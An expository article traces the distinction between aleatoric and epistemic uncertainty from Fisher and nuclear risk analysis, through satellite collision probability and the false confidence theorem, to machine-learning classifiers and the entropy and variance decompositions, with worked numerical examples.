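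The connection with the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is looser. The closest parallel is Fisher's description of "two different measures of rational belief appropriate to different cases". Someone who knows the population uses probability to express uncertainty about the sample, and someone who knows the sample uses likelihood to express uncertainty about the population. This closely resembles the modern pair, but Fisher was assigning different measures to different problems, not dividing the uncertainty of one prediction into two parts. The analysis of variance does divide a total in two, but the part between groups contains real differences between treatments as well as error, so it isn't a measure of ignorance.

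No known source credits Fisher with the terms "aleatory" or "epistemic". Histories of the two words trace their use through Hacking and the engineers who assessed the risks of nuclear plants and other structures.

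## How risk engineers named and used the distinction, 1975 to 2019

Engineers needed two layers of probability because they had to estimate the risk of accidents that had rarely or never happened. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 included curves showing how often nuclear accidents would kill at least ten people, at least a hundred, and so on. In 1978, a review committee's main criticism concerned the uncertainty of those curves, according to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). But an estimate that something happens once in a million years already expresses uncertainty, so it was unclear what it meant to be uncertain about the estimate as well.

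### Beliefs about frequencies

Kaplan and Garrick used *frequency* for the result of repeated trials, even if the trials take place only in a thought experiment, and *probability* for a degree of belief. They defined the probability scale by comparison with a blind draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident of the win as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. They thought the two schools of statisticians were both right but had been using one word for two ideas.

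A risk analysis in their sense is a list of scenarios, each with a frequency and an amount of damage. The frequency is what the records would show after millions of years of operation. Nobody has those records, so the analyst gives a probability distribution over the possible frequencies. The result is a family of risk curves, one for each level of confidence. An analyst who reads the frequency for a given amount of damage off the 90% curve is 90% confident that damage of that size or worse happens no more often than that.

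One of their examples is a turbine that sometimes shuts down, or "trips". Let $\lambda$ be its long-run number of trips per year. Suppose that experience at similar plants suggests a prior proportional to $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4. This plant has had 3 trips in 4 years. If trips occur independently at a steady rate, the likelihood is proportional to $\lambda^3e^{-4\lambda}$, so the posterior is

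$$p(\lambda\mid\text{3 trips in 4 years}) \;\propto\; \lambda e^{-\lambda}\cdot\lambda^3e^{-4\lambda} \;=\; \lambda^4e^{-5\lambda},$$

which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.45.

Critics of the 1975 study had also objected that no list of accidents is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for accidents that nobody has thought of, and using the fact that none has happened yet as evidence about its frequency. If an analyst starts with an exponential prior averaging one such accident in 100 reactor-years, then 400 reactor-years without one lower the average to one in 500. If the prior average is one in 10,000, the same record lowers it only to one in 10,400. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same information must reach the same curves, but this is hard to apply when the information includes no accidents and the answer depends so heavily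 on the prior.

Stores for radioactive waste raise the same problem over a much longer period. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico has to meet US standards covering 10,000 years. Helton, Martell and Tierney (2000), in *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, describe how the plant's analysts separated "stochastic" uncertainty about which disruptions will occur from "subjective" uncertainty about the many inputs whose values they could not determine precisely. The paper gives "aleatory" and "epistemic" as synonyms. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, makes a similar division. The risk model describes random events, and the guidance covers lack of knowledge about the model's parameters, its form or the scenarios it leaves out.

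### Labels that depend on the study

In 1996 Jon Helton and David Burmaster edited a special issue of *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* on treating aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in assessments of complex systems. In it, Stephen Hora argued that the right label for an uncertain quantity depends on the purpose of the study. The permeability of rock could illustrate this. If someone is assessing a single waste store, the rock beneath it has a fixed permeability that nobody has measured well, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Someone designing a container for hundreds of sites can treat the variation between sites as aleatoric.

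In earthquake studies, the label "aleatoric" or "epistemic" can change even when the site and purpose stay the same. A committee of specialists had advised analysts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty throughout and to show the epistemic part in full. A National Academies panel reviewed this advice in *Treatment of Uncertainty* (1997) and replied that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which of several legitimate models the analyst picks.

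Suppose one model scatters earthquakes at random over a region and gives a site a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging shaking each year. Another gives a 1 in 10 chance that an undiscovered fault lies nearby. If the fault exists, the annual chance of damaging shaking is 1 in 100, and if not, the site is safe. Both models give an average hazard of 1 in 1,000. The first has no epistemic uncertainty, so its median hazard is also 1 in 1,000. In the second, the median is zero and the 95th percentile is 1 in 100. An engineer who designs for the median would protect the building under the first model but not the second. The panel therefore objected to basing decisions on the median or any other percentile, because the result depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

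Drawing on work by Daniele Veneziano, the panel recommended using the average alone only if the estimate is unlikely to change during the life of the project. Otherwise, the owner should consider how far new evidence might move it. Strengthening the building might cost \$1 million during construction and \$20 million afterwards. If a survey next year will settle whether the fault exists, waiting carries a 1 in 10 chance of a \$20 million bill. The expected cost of waiting is \$2 million, so strengthening the building now is cheaper, even if the present average is within the legal limit. The relevant quantity here is how much of the total uncertainty future research could remove, however the analyst labels it.

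Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, built this dependence into the definitions. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric otherwise. The categories therefore make sense only within a particular model. For the designer of a planned building, uncertainty about the strength of its concrete is aleatoric, because the designer can only specify a mix and accept the variation. Once the building stands, an inspector can drill out samples, so the uncertainty becomes epistemic. Chabridon (2020) summarises their view as saying that the label depends more on the analyst's choice than on nature.

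These definitions are practical because an engineer can use them to see where further work could help. Their drawback is that a modeller who can't think of any way to improve a model has, by definition, no epistemic uncertainty about it, however little they know. Not all engineers have adopted these definitions. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, call the 2009 paper seminal, yet define aleatoric uncertainty as an irreducible property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) also calls aleatoric uncertainty irreducible.

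### Why shared ignorance makes parts fail together

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the labels matter even if they are a choice. Their most important reason is that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and an engineer who mislabels it may miss the dependence.

Take a pump with two backup parts of the same design. If each part fails when needed with a known probability of 0.1, independently of the other, both fail with probability $0.1^2=0.01$. Now suppose the engineer does not know the failure rate of this design. It is either 0.01 or 0.19, with equal probability. Each part still has an average failure probability of 0.1, but the probability that both fail is

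$$\tfrac12(0.01)^2+\tfrac12(0.19)^2 \;=\; 0.0181,$$

almost twice as high. For any distribution of the common rate $\theta$, the probability of a double failure is

$$\mathrm{E}[\theta^2] \;=\; (\mathrm{E}[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

so the excess over the usual calculation is exactly the variance of the engineer's beliefs about the rate, here 0.0081. Nothing physical passes from one part to the other. If the first part fails, the design is probably the bad one, so the probability that the second fails rises from 0.1 to 0.18.

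The error grows as the engineer adds more backups:

| Identical parts | All fail, rate known to be 0.1 | All fail, rate 0.01 or 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0034 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00065 |

The result depends on both parts having the *same* unknown rate. If the two parts came from different makers, and each maker's rate were independently 0.01 or 0.19, the probability of a double failure would be 0.01 again. A simulation of identical parts therefore has to draw one rate on each run and use it for both parts, because drawing a separate rate for each gives the wrong answer. Reactor analysts call this link between the rates the "state-of-knowledge correlation". EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, gives guidance on it, and the NRC tells analysts to assess how much it matters.

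Uncertainty about a failure rate that both parts share can also lower the calculated risk. If the pump works only when both parts work, the probability that at least one fails is 0.19 with a known rate of 0.1 and 0.182 with the unknown common rate, because the parts are then more likely to fail together.

Dependence also arises over time. Suppose a structure's chance of failing each year is either 0.01 or 0.19, with equal probability. An engineer who treats each year as an independent 0.1 chance of failure calculates a 0.35 probability that it survives ten years, but the correct figure is 0.51. Ten years of survival are also evidence that its yearly chance is 0.01, and they reduce the probability of failure in the eleventh year to 0.03. If the 0.1 were pure chance, that probability would still be 0.1.

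In these examples the average failure probability of one part was the same with or without ignorance. That is not true in general. Li and colleagues consider a structure whose strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. Both are normally distributed, and the structure fails if the load exceeds the strength. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the failure probability is

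$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{50-20}{\sqrt{10^2+4^2}}\right) \approx 0.0027.$$

If the mean strength is instead 45 or 55 with equal probability, the two failure probabilities are about 0.0101 and 0.0006. Their average is 0.0054, twice the original figure, because the weaker case adds more risk than the stronger case removes.

An engineer may know only that the mean strength lies between 45 and 55, with no basis for weighting the values. Li and colleagues describe a method for this situation, the *probability box*, which would report the whole range from 0.0006 to 0.0101. Scott Ferson and Lev Ginzburg argued in the 1996 special issue that ignorance and variability need different mathematics. If we know only that two quantities each lie between 0 and 1, we can conclude only that their sum lies between 0 and 2. Giving each a uniform distribution produces a 75% probability that the sum lies between 0.5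 and 1.5, but that result comes from the choice of distribution. Most engineers still use probability for both ignorance and variability, and *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) finds no reason not to.

### When bad data makes a satellite look safe

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, found a practical case against using probability for ignorance. Satellite operators receive warnings that two objects will pass close to each other, and must decide whether to move one of them. Tracking data give an estimated miss distance $D$, with an error of standard deviation $S$ in each direction. The objects collide if the true distance is less than their combined radius $R$. When $R$ is small compared with $S$, the usual calculation gives approximately

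$$P(\text{collision}) \;\approx\; \frac{R^2}{2S^2}\,e^{-D^2/(2S^2)}.$$

The exponential rises as the data get worse, because a collision becomes more compatible with the estimate. But the first factor falls, because the same belief is spread over a larger area and the small region where the objects would collide gets less of it. For a combined radius of 5 metres:

| Tracking error $S$ | Estimated miss of 100 m | Estimated direct hit |
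|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.000007 | 0.02 |
| 71 m | 0.0009 | 0.0025 |
| 500 m | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Past a certain point, worse data lower the computed risk, an effect that aerospace researchers call *probability dilution*. Balch and colleagues point out that the calculation would make sense if the spread were aleatoric. If two satellites are on a collision course and a faulty thruster pushes one of them in a random direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely. Worse data, however, widen the spread in the computed paths without moving either satellite.

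When the tracking error is ten times the combined radius, an operator always computes at least a 99.5% probability that the satellites will miss, even if they are about to collide. Errors of this size are common. One team at NASA responds by treating any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. This threshold catches 91% of impending head-on collisions when the error is ten times the combined radius and 65% when it is twenty times. It catches none when the error is above about 34 times the combined radius, which is 170 metres for two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres.

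Balch and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their *false confidence theorem* covers any method that turns data into a probability density over an unknown quantity, provided the density has a finite peak. That includes most Bayesian posteriors and also Fisher's fiducial distributions. For any true value, there is some false statement that the method will almost always consider almost certain. Formally, for any true value $\theta$ and any $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta$ such that

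$$\Pr\big(\text{belief in } A \,\ge\, 1-\alpha\big)\;\ge\;p,$$

where the probability is over the data that might have been collected.

The proof uses the fact that probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability not assigned to a small interval around the true value goes to the false statement that the value lies outside it. Suppose a measurement has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the prior is uniform, and the true value is 3. The posterior density is never above 0.4, so the probability that the value lies between 2.99 and 3.01 is at most 0.008, whatever the measurement. The probability assigned to the false statement that it lies outside that interval is therefore at least 0.992. A smaller interval around the true value would make this probability even higher.

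Nobody would normally ask about the interval from 2.99 to 3.01, and an analyst cannot pick it out without knowing the answer. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case whether the affected statements matter in practice. They matter in the satellite problem because "the satellites will miss" is a statement of this type. Balch and colleagues therefore conclude that on this question "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong".

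A Bayesian can reply that the 99.5% probability of safety is correct. If the true distances of many passes are spread evenly over a region much wider than the tracking error, then 1 in 200 of the passes with an estimated direct hit and an error of ten times the combined radius ends in a collision. The 99.5% applies to all 200, including the one that collides. Balch and colleagues ask how often the method gives a warning when a collision is coming, whereas the posterior probability is how often a collision is coming when the data look like this. Poorer tracking lowers the computed collision probability for passes that look dangerous and raises it for passes that look safe, but the total over all passes stays the same.

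This reply is convincing as long as the prior matches the real mix of passes. Balch and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a posterior based on such a prior is arguably itself an aleatoric probability. If the prior is only a convention, nothing guarantees that 1 in 200 is the right figure.

The Bayesian would also say that a low collision probability is no reason to do nothing if the data are poor. Suppose a collision costs as much as 10,000 manoeuvres. With a tracking error of 500 metres, the collision probability is 0.00005 even when the estimated path is a direct hit, so ignoring the risk has an expected cost of half a manoeuvre. Moving the satellite is not worth it, but perfect tracking data would be worth buying for up to about half the cost of a manoeuvre.

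Balch and colleagues instead propose drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position that would contain the true position in 99.9% of cases, and manoeuvring whenever the two regions overlap. This caps the rate of collisions at 0.227% of passes, whatever the quality of the data, and requires no prior. The rule avoids false confidence because it does not force belief in a collision and belief in a miss to add up to 1. When the regions overlap, the operator has no positive support for either outcome, which resembles the gap between Dempster's upper and lower probabilities.

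That guarantee requires many manoeuvres. If the 500-metre error comes equally from the two satellites, the regions overlap whenever the estimated miss distance is less than about 2.8 kilometres. If passes are spread evenly, only about one in 300,000 of the resulting manoeuvres would prevent a collision. Balch and colleagues expect navigators with several days' warning to collect more tracking data before deciding, which shrinks the regions.

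## Senge and colleagues bring the distinction to machine learning, 2014

Machine-learning researchers used both terms before anyone built a classifier around them. Lawrence (2012), in *Machine Learning Motivation*, lecture slides from Sheffield University, illustrates epistemic uncertainty with the colour of someone's socks and aleatoric uncertainty with where a dropped sheet of paper lands. The course used ordinary probability for both. Senge, Bösner and colleagues (2014), in *Reliable classification*, designed a classifier that reports the two separately. Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the paper, and Waegeman believe it was the first to argue explicitly for the distinction in machine learning. They credit Meelis Kull and Peter Flach with a very similar argument in the same year. Kull and Flach's example is a forecast of rain, where the forecaster may have little doubt that 50% is the right probability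 on one day, yet put little trust in an estimate of 20% on another.

Senge and colleagues had medical diagnosis in mind. A doctor who knows too little about a disease can read up on it or ask a colleague before deciding. But a probability of 1/2 does not show whether this would help, just as it does not distinguish a coin known to be fair from one that has never been tossed.

Senge and colleagues blame the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Under this rule, more support for heads means less support for tails, so nobody can call both outcomes plausible. But the distributions over the bias also obey the rule and still differ between the two coins, so the rule causes trouble only after the learner has averaged. Senge and colleagues therefore keep a distribution over models and replace the averaging step.

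### From plausible models to plausible classes

Their replacement comes from *possibility theory*, which gives every event two numbers. The *plausibility* of an event is how consistent it is with the evidence, and its *necessity* is 1 minus the plausibility of the opposite event. Someone who knows nothing about a coin can give heads and tails a plausibility of 1 each, so each has a necessity of 0.

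Suppose the learner must classify a new input $x$ as positive or negative, and each model $h$ gives the positive class a probability $h(x)$. The plausibility of a model is its relative likelihood $R(h)$, so the best-fitting model has plausibility 1. The support that a model gives to the positive class is 0 when $h(x)$ is at most 1/2, and it rises linearly to 1 as $h(x)$ increases from 1/2 to 1.

A class is plausible insofar as some plausible model strongly supports it. For each model, the method takes the smaller of the model's plausibility and its support for the class, and then searches for the model that makes this number largest:

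$$\pi(+) = \sup_h \min\big(R(h),\ \max(2h(x)-1,\,0)\big),$$
$$\pi(-) = \sup_h \min\big(R(h),\ \max(1-2h(x),\,0)\big).$$

The two degrees of uncertainty follow directly:

$$u_e = \min\big(\pi(+),\pi(-)\big), \qquad u_a = 1-\max\big(\pi(+),\pi(-)\big).$$

Epistemic uncertainty is the degree to which both classes are plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty is the degree to which neither is. The remainder, $1-u_e-u_a$, is the difference between the two plausibilities and counts as preference for the more plausible class, which the classifier predicts. Senge and colleagues took this division from the theory of fuzzy preferences, where a person comparing two options can prefer one, find them equally good, or be unable to compare them, each to some degree.

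In this method, a plausible class is one that a credible model clearly favours. This differs from standard possibility theory, which requires at least one outcome to be fully plausible. If a coin is known to be fair, the only credible model gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2 and favours neither side, so heads and tails both have a plausibility of 0, even though both are possible.

### The coin

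Before the first toss, every bias has a relative likelihood of 1. A two-headed coin fully supports heads and a two-tailed coin fully supports tails, so heads and tails each have a plausibility of 1. The epistemic degree is therefore 1 and the aleatoric degree is 0.

Now suppose that half of $N$ tosses land heads. The best-fitting bias is 1/2, which gives no support to heads. As $\theta$ rises above 1/2, the support for heads grows and the relative likelihood falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they meet:

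$$\big[4\theta(1-\theta)\big]^{N/2} = 2\theta-1.$$

Writing $u$ for $2\theta-1$ turns $4\theta(1-\theta)$ into $1-u^2$, and the equation becomes

$$(1-u^2)^{N/2} = u.$$

Tails has the same plausibility as heads by symmetry, so $u$ is the epistemic degree and $1-u$ is the aleatoric degree. For ten tosses, $u$ is about 0.41, at a bias of about 0.70. When a sample has unequal numbers of heads and tails, the same calculation is needed separately for each side.

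| Evidence about the coin | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Preference for heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 heads in 10 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Known to be fair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| 80 heads in 100 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Known bias of 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

As tosses of a fair coin accumulate, the uncertainty changes from epistemic to aleatoric. The total stays at 1, because even knowing for certain that the coin is fair does not help predict the next toss.

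The aleatoric degree of 0 in the first row looks wrong, since an untossed coin may well be fair. Hüllermeier and Waegeman answer that this degree is only a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, which the learner can't yet confirm. The preference, by contrast, tends to be too high. After 8 heads in 10 tosses it is 0.68, compared with 0.60 for a coin whose bias is known to be 0.8. This is because the plausibility of heads is based on the most favourable credible bias (here about 0.88), not a typical one.

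The epistemic degree measures only doubt about which class is more probable, not all doubt about the probability itself. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, it is practically zero, even though every probability of heads from 0.76 to 0.84 still has a relative likelihood above 1/2. More tosses would therefore help someone set the odds for a bet, but not decide whether to call heads or tails.

New data can also raise the epistemic degree. After a single toss that lands heads, the relative likelihood of a bias $\theta$ is just $\theta$. The plausibility of tails is the solution of $\theta = 1-2\theta$, so the epistemic degree drops from 1 to 1/3. If the second toss lands tails, it rises to 0.62. This is reasonable for a measure of doubt about which outcome to predict, but it means the degree doesn't simply track how much data the learner has seen.

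### The chest-pain study

Senge and colleagues tried the method on data from an earlier study, in which 74 general practitioners had recruited 1,199 patients aged 35 or over with chest pain. The doctors had to judge whether coronary heart disease was the cause. After six months of follow-up, a panel of a cardiologist, a general practitioner and a researcher diagnosed each patient and attributed the pain to heart disease in 135 cases. The dataset was especially suitable because it also included each doctor's own estimate of the probability of heart disease, which machine-learning datasets rarely include.

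The classifiers used five yes-or-no predictors: whether the patient thought the pain came from the heart, whether pressing on the chest reproduced it, whether the patient had known vascular disease, whether the pain depended on exercise, and a combination of age and sex. These allow only 32 kinds of patient. A *table classifier* estimated the frequency of heart disease separately for each kind. *Logistic regression* gave each predictor a weight that didn't depend on the values of the others, so data from one kind of patient could inform its estimates for another.

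Predicting from the plausibilities barely changed accuracy. With or without the method, logistic regression was right for 92.1% of patients. The table classifier was right for 91.5% with it and 91.6% without. Both were only about three percentage points better than calling every patient free of heart disease, which would have been right 88.7% of the time.

As the training set grew from about 20 patients to about 220, the average epistemic degree fell for both classifiers, while the aleatoric degree rose slightly and then stayed near 0.1. The epistemic degree was much higher for the table classifier, which assumes less, so it needs more data.

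The two degrees differed within individual groups of patients. In a group of 86 patients, 14% of whom had heart disease, the table classifier's epistemic degree was 0 and its aleatoric degree was 0.26. In a group of 17, 41% of whom had heart disease, the degrees were 0.25 and 0.55. Across all groups, the rank correlation between epistemic degree and group size was −0.91 for the table classifier but only −0.15 for logistic regression.

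Senge and colleagues also compared the classifiers' uncertainty with the doctors'. They converted a doctor's probability $p$ into an uncertainty of $1-|2p-1|$, which is 1 at even odds and 0 at certainty. The rank correlation between this value and the classifier's total uncertainty, $u_e+u_a$, was a little over 0.5 for logistic regression and 0.43 for the table classifier. The doctors had years of experience and could see far more than five facts about each patient, so a perfect match was unlikely.

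In the last test, the classifiers could decline to diagnose the patients they were most uncertain about. Their accuracy on the remaining patients rose as they rejected more. The doctors' accuracy also rose when Senge and colleagues rejected the cases the doctors were least sure about. The doctors were less accurate than the classifiers overall, but they evidently knew which of their diagnoses were likely to be wrong. Logistic regression produced similar curves of accuracy against rejection rate on eight standard datasets.

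These last two tests use the sum of the two degrees, so they don't show whether the method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For logistic regression, the epistemic degree was almost zero in nearly every group of patients. The total was therefore close to twice the probability of the less likely diagnosis, which is the same quantity that $1-|2p-1|$ gives for a doctor. An ordinary logistic regression would have ranked the patients in nearly the same order, but Senge and colleagues did not report that comparison. The table classifier's response to group size is better evidence for the separation, although a measure built on relative likelihood is almost certain to respond to the number of cases.

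### What the method takes for granted

Senge and colleagues acknowledge that their degrees depend on the model class being right. Two combinations of the five predictors each occurred in just one patient. When such a patient was in the test data, the table classifier had no training case with the same combination, and its epistemic degree was 0.999. The epistemic degree of logistic regression was 0 for both, because the weights it had learned from other patients left no doubt about which diagnosis was more probable. The zero is justified if the predictors act independently of each other. If, say, pain during exercise means something different in patients with vascular disease, the zero is wrong, and the method would not reveal the error.

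A very flexible model class causes the reverse problem. The paper describes two groups of points that a straight line can separate, and a new point that every such line puts in the negative group. If the learner also allows curved boundaries, some of them fit the data equally well but put the new point in the positive group. A label counts as plausible if even one well-fitting model predicts it, however contrived that model is. A large neural network can often fit its training data perfectly and, depending on its weights, give either answer on a new input. The formula would then put the epistemic degree near 1 for almost all inputs, whereas Bayesian averaging would give contrived models little weight if they had low prior probability.

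The other obstacle was computing time, because the search for the most favourable model has to start again for every new input. With five predictors, it took about 1.5 seconds per prediction. Later work made the search more manageable for particular models. *Reliable Multi-class Classification based on Pairwise Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, by Nguyen, Destercke and colleagues, describes a method for logistic regression. The method first fixes the predicted probability for the new input, for instance at 0.7. Among the weights that produce this prediction, the likelihood has a single peak, which standard software can find. The method repeats this for up to 50 probabilities on each side of 1/2 and keeps the best result.

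Decision trees need no such search at prediction time. A tree sorts inputs into regions and predicts one probability throughout each region, so each region acts like a coin. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, point out that the degrees depend only on the numbers of positive and negative examples in the region, so a programmer can calculate them in advance. For a *random forest*, an ensemble of many such trees, they average each degree over the trees. This average misses disagreement between trees, which is also a sign of ignorance. If half the trees confidently predict one class and half the other, every tree has a low epistemic degree, and so does the forest.

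In *A Reliable Version of Choquistic Regression based on Evidence Theory*, Ramel, Pichon and Delmotte kept the relative likelihood but changed the steps that follow. They started from a version of logistic regression in which predictors can interact, which relaxes the assumption that caused trouble above. To measure ignorance, they used a method derived from Dempster's work instead of the one Senge and colleagues had used. It gives each class a degree of belief, which measures the evidence that supports the class, and a plausibility, which measures the evidence that does not contradict it. They said they chose this method because the statistical theory behind it was better developed and because an experiment in active learning had suggested that its measure of ignorance was useful.

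### Many classes, and choosing what to label

The original method handles only two classes. Nguyen, Destercke and colleagues extended it in 2018 by training a classifier for every pair of classes. Each pair gets a degree of preference for each class, a degree of aleatoric uncertainty and a degree of epistemic uncertainty. An optimisation program then searches for the most probable ranking of all the classes. Two classes may be tied in the ranking if the uncertainty between them is mainly aleatoric, or left unranked against each other if it is mainly epistemic. The ranking has to be consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. The final prediction is the set of classes that no other class beats.

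In their worked example with five classes, the comparison between classes 1 and 2 has an epistemic degree of 0.6, an aleatoric degree of 0.3 and a preference of only 0.1. The program leaves these two unranked. Classes 4 and 5 tie, with an aleatoric degree of 0.5, but both lose to other classes, and the prediction is "1 or 2".

Senge and colleagues tested their method on 15 datasets against a voting method that always names one class and an existing cautious method, which can name several. A correct single answer scored 1. A pair containing the right answer scored 0.8 under one scoring rule and 0.65 under the other, while guessing between the two classes would score 0.5 on average. The new method had the best average rank under both rules. It was significantly better than voting only under the 0.8 rule, and significantly better than the other cautious method only under the 0.65 rule. On a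 dataset with 15 classes, voting was right half the time overall but less than 30% of the time on the inputs for which the new method gave more than one answer, so the new method was cautious on inputs that were harder to classify.

These scores, however, depend only on the final set of classes. The score is the same whether two classes are both in the set because the learner knows too little to compare them or because they are about equally probable. As in the chest-pain study, the experiment shows that the method recognises difficult cases but not that it correctly identifies why they are difficult.

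Active learning gives a more direct test, because only one of the two degrees should help. The usual strategy is to request a label for the input whose predicted probability is closest to 1/2. Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning*, show how this can go wrong with *naive Bayes*, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. Their example has four kinds of input, and the most uncertain kind belongs to one class 40% of the time and to the other 60%. More labels can't remove this uncertainty, so the learner keeps requesting them for that kind. The lopsided sample then distorts its estimates for the other inputs. For one kind, the estimated probability of its more common class falls from 0.63 to 0.45, so the learner predicts the wrong class.

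The epistemic degree should protect against this trap because it shrinks as labels accumulate. A region with 5 positive and 5 negative examples is as uncertain as one with 50 of each by the usual measure, but their epistemic degrees are 0.41 and 0.18, so the learner would request a label from the first region. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, tested this rule on eight datasets, starting with labels for 10% of the data and letting the learner request labels for another 30%. The classifier predicted each input's class from its labelled neighbours. The epistemic degree worked best and the aleatoric degree worst, much as in the later experiments that Gruber and colleagues cite. The epistemic degree's advantage over the usual strategy was modest but fairly consistent, and decision trees gave similar results.

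The advantage largely disappeared with logistic regression, even though the learner started with labels for only 1% of the data. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier suggest that the linearity assumption is so strong that a few labels remove most of the epistemic uncertainty.

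## Splitting a prediction's variance and entropy, 1956 to 2018

Senge and colleagues replaced the averaging step because an average does not show how much the models disagree. Most deep-learning researchers kept the average and measured the disagreement separately, by dividing the spread of the averaged prediction into the part that the models predict individually and the part that comes from differences between them.

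### The two splits

Suppose that for some input, model $\theta$ predicts an outcome $y$ with mean $m_\theta$ and variance $v_\theta$. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so the average of $y^2$ under this model is $v_\theta+m_\theta^2$. Averaging this over the models and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{E}[v_\theta]+\mathrm{E}[m_\theta^2]-(\mathrm{E}[m_\theta])^2 = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[v_\theta]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(m_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

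Statisticians call this the *law of total variance*. Fisher's analysis of variance uses the same identity, with treatments in place of models.

The split for entropy is

$$\underbrace{H(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_\theta[H(y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $H(y)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and $\mathrm{E}_\theta[H(y\mid\theta)]$ is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Their difference, $I(y;\theta)$, is the mutual information, which is the number of bits by which the outcome's entropy would fall, on average, if we learned which model is right. It can't be negative, because averaging predictions never makes the result less spread out than the individual predictions are on average.

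Take an ensemble of two equally weighted models that give the positive class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit and a variance of 0.25. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a variance of 0.09, and each mean lies 0.4 from the average, so

$$1 = 0.47+0.53, \qquad 0.25 = 0.09+0.16.$$

If both models predict 0.5, the totals are the same but all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The table adds three more cases:

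| Predictions | Entropy: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Variance: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Untossed coin, uniform prior | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

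The two measures can rank inputs differently by epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two models predict probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 for one input, and 0 and 0.2 for another. Epistemic uncertainty is higher for the first input when measured by variance, but higher for the second when measured by entropy. This is because a single positive outcome on the second input would rule out the model that predicted 0, while no single outcome on the first would be strong evidence for either 0.35 or 0.65.

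Senge and colleagues' method gave the untossed coin an epistemic degree of 1 and an aleatoric degree of 0, but the entropy split makes its uncertainty mostly aleatoric, because most of the possible biases would leave the next toss hard to predict. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats the aleatoric term, 0.72 bits, as an estimate of the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. The true value could be anything from 0, for a two-headed coin, to 1, for a fair one. The average is the best estimate under squared error, but it can be far from the true value, and any error in it appears in the epistemic term with the opposite sign. Some researchers also object to using mutual information as a measure of ignorance.

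### What an experiment is expected to teach

The epistemic term is older than its name. In 1956 Dennis Lindley wanted a way to compare experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. He measured the information in an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs about a parameter:

$$H(\theta)-\mathrm{E}_y[H(\theta\mid y)].$$

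Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, so the experimenter starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which it is. If a toss lands heads, the probability that the chance is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Tails also leaves 0.47 bits. The toss therefore provides 0.53 bits of information, which equals the epistemic term for the two-model ensemble.

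The two numbers match because the joint entropy of $y$ and $\theta$ can be built up in either order:

$$H(\theta)+H(y\mid\theta) = H(y)+H(\theta\mid y),$$

where $H(y\mid\theta)$ and $H(\theta\mid y)$ are averages. Moving one term to each side gives

$$H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid y) = H(y)-H(y\mid\theta).$$

On average, the outcome reveals as much about the parameter as the parameter would reveal about the outcome.

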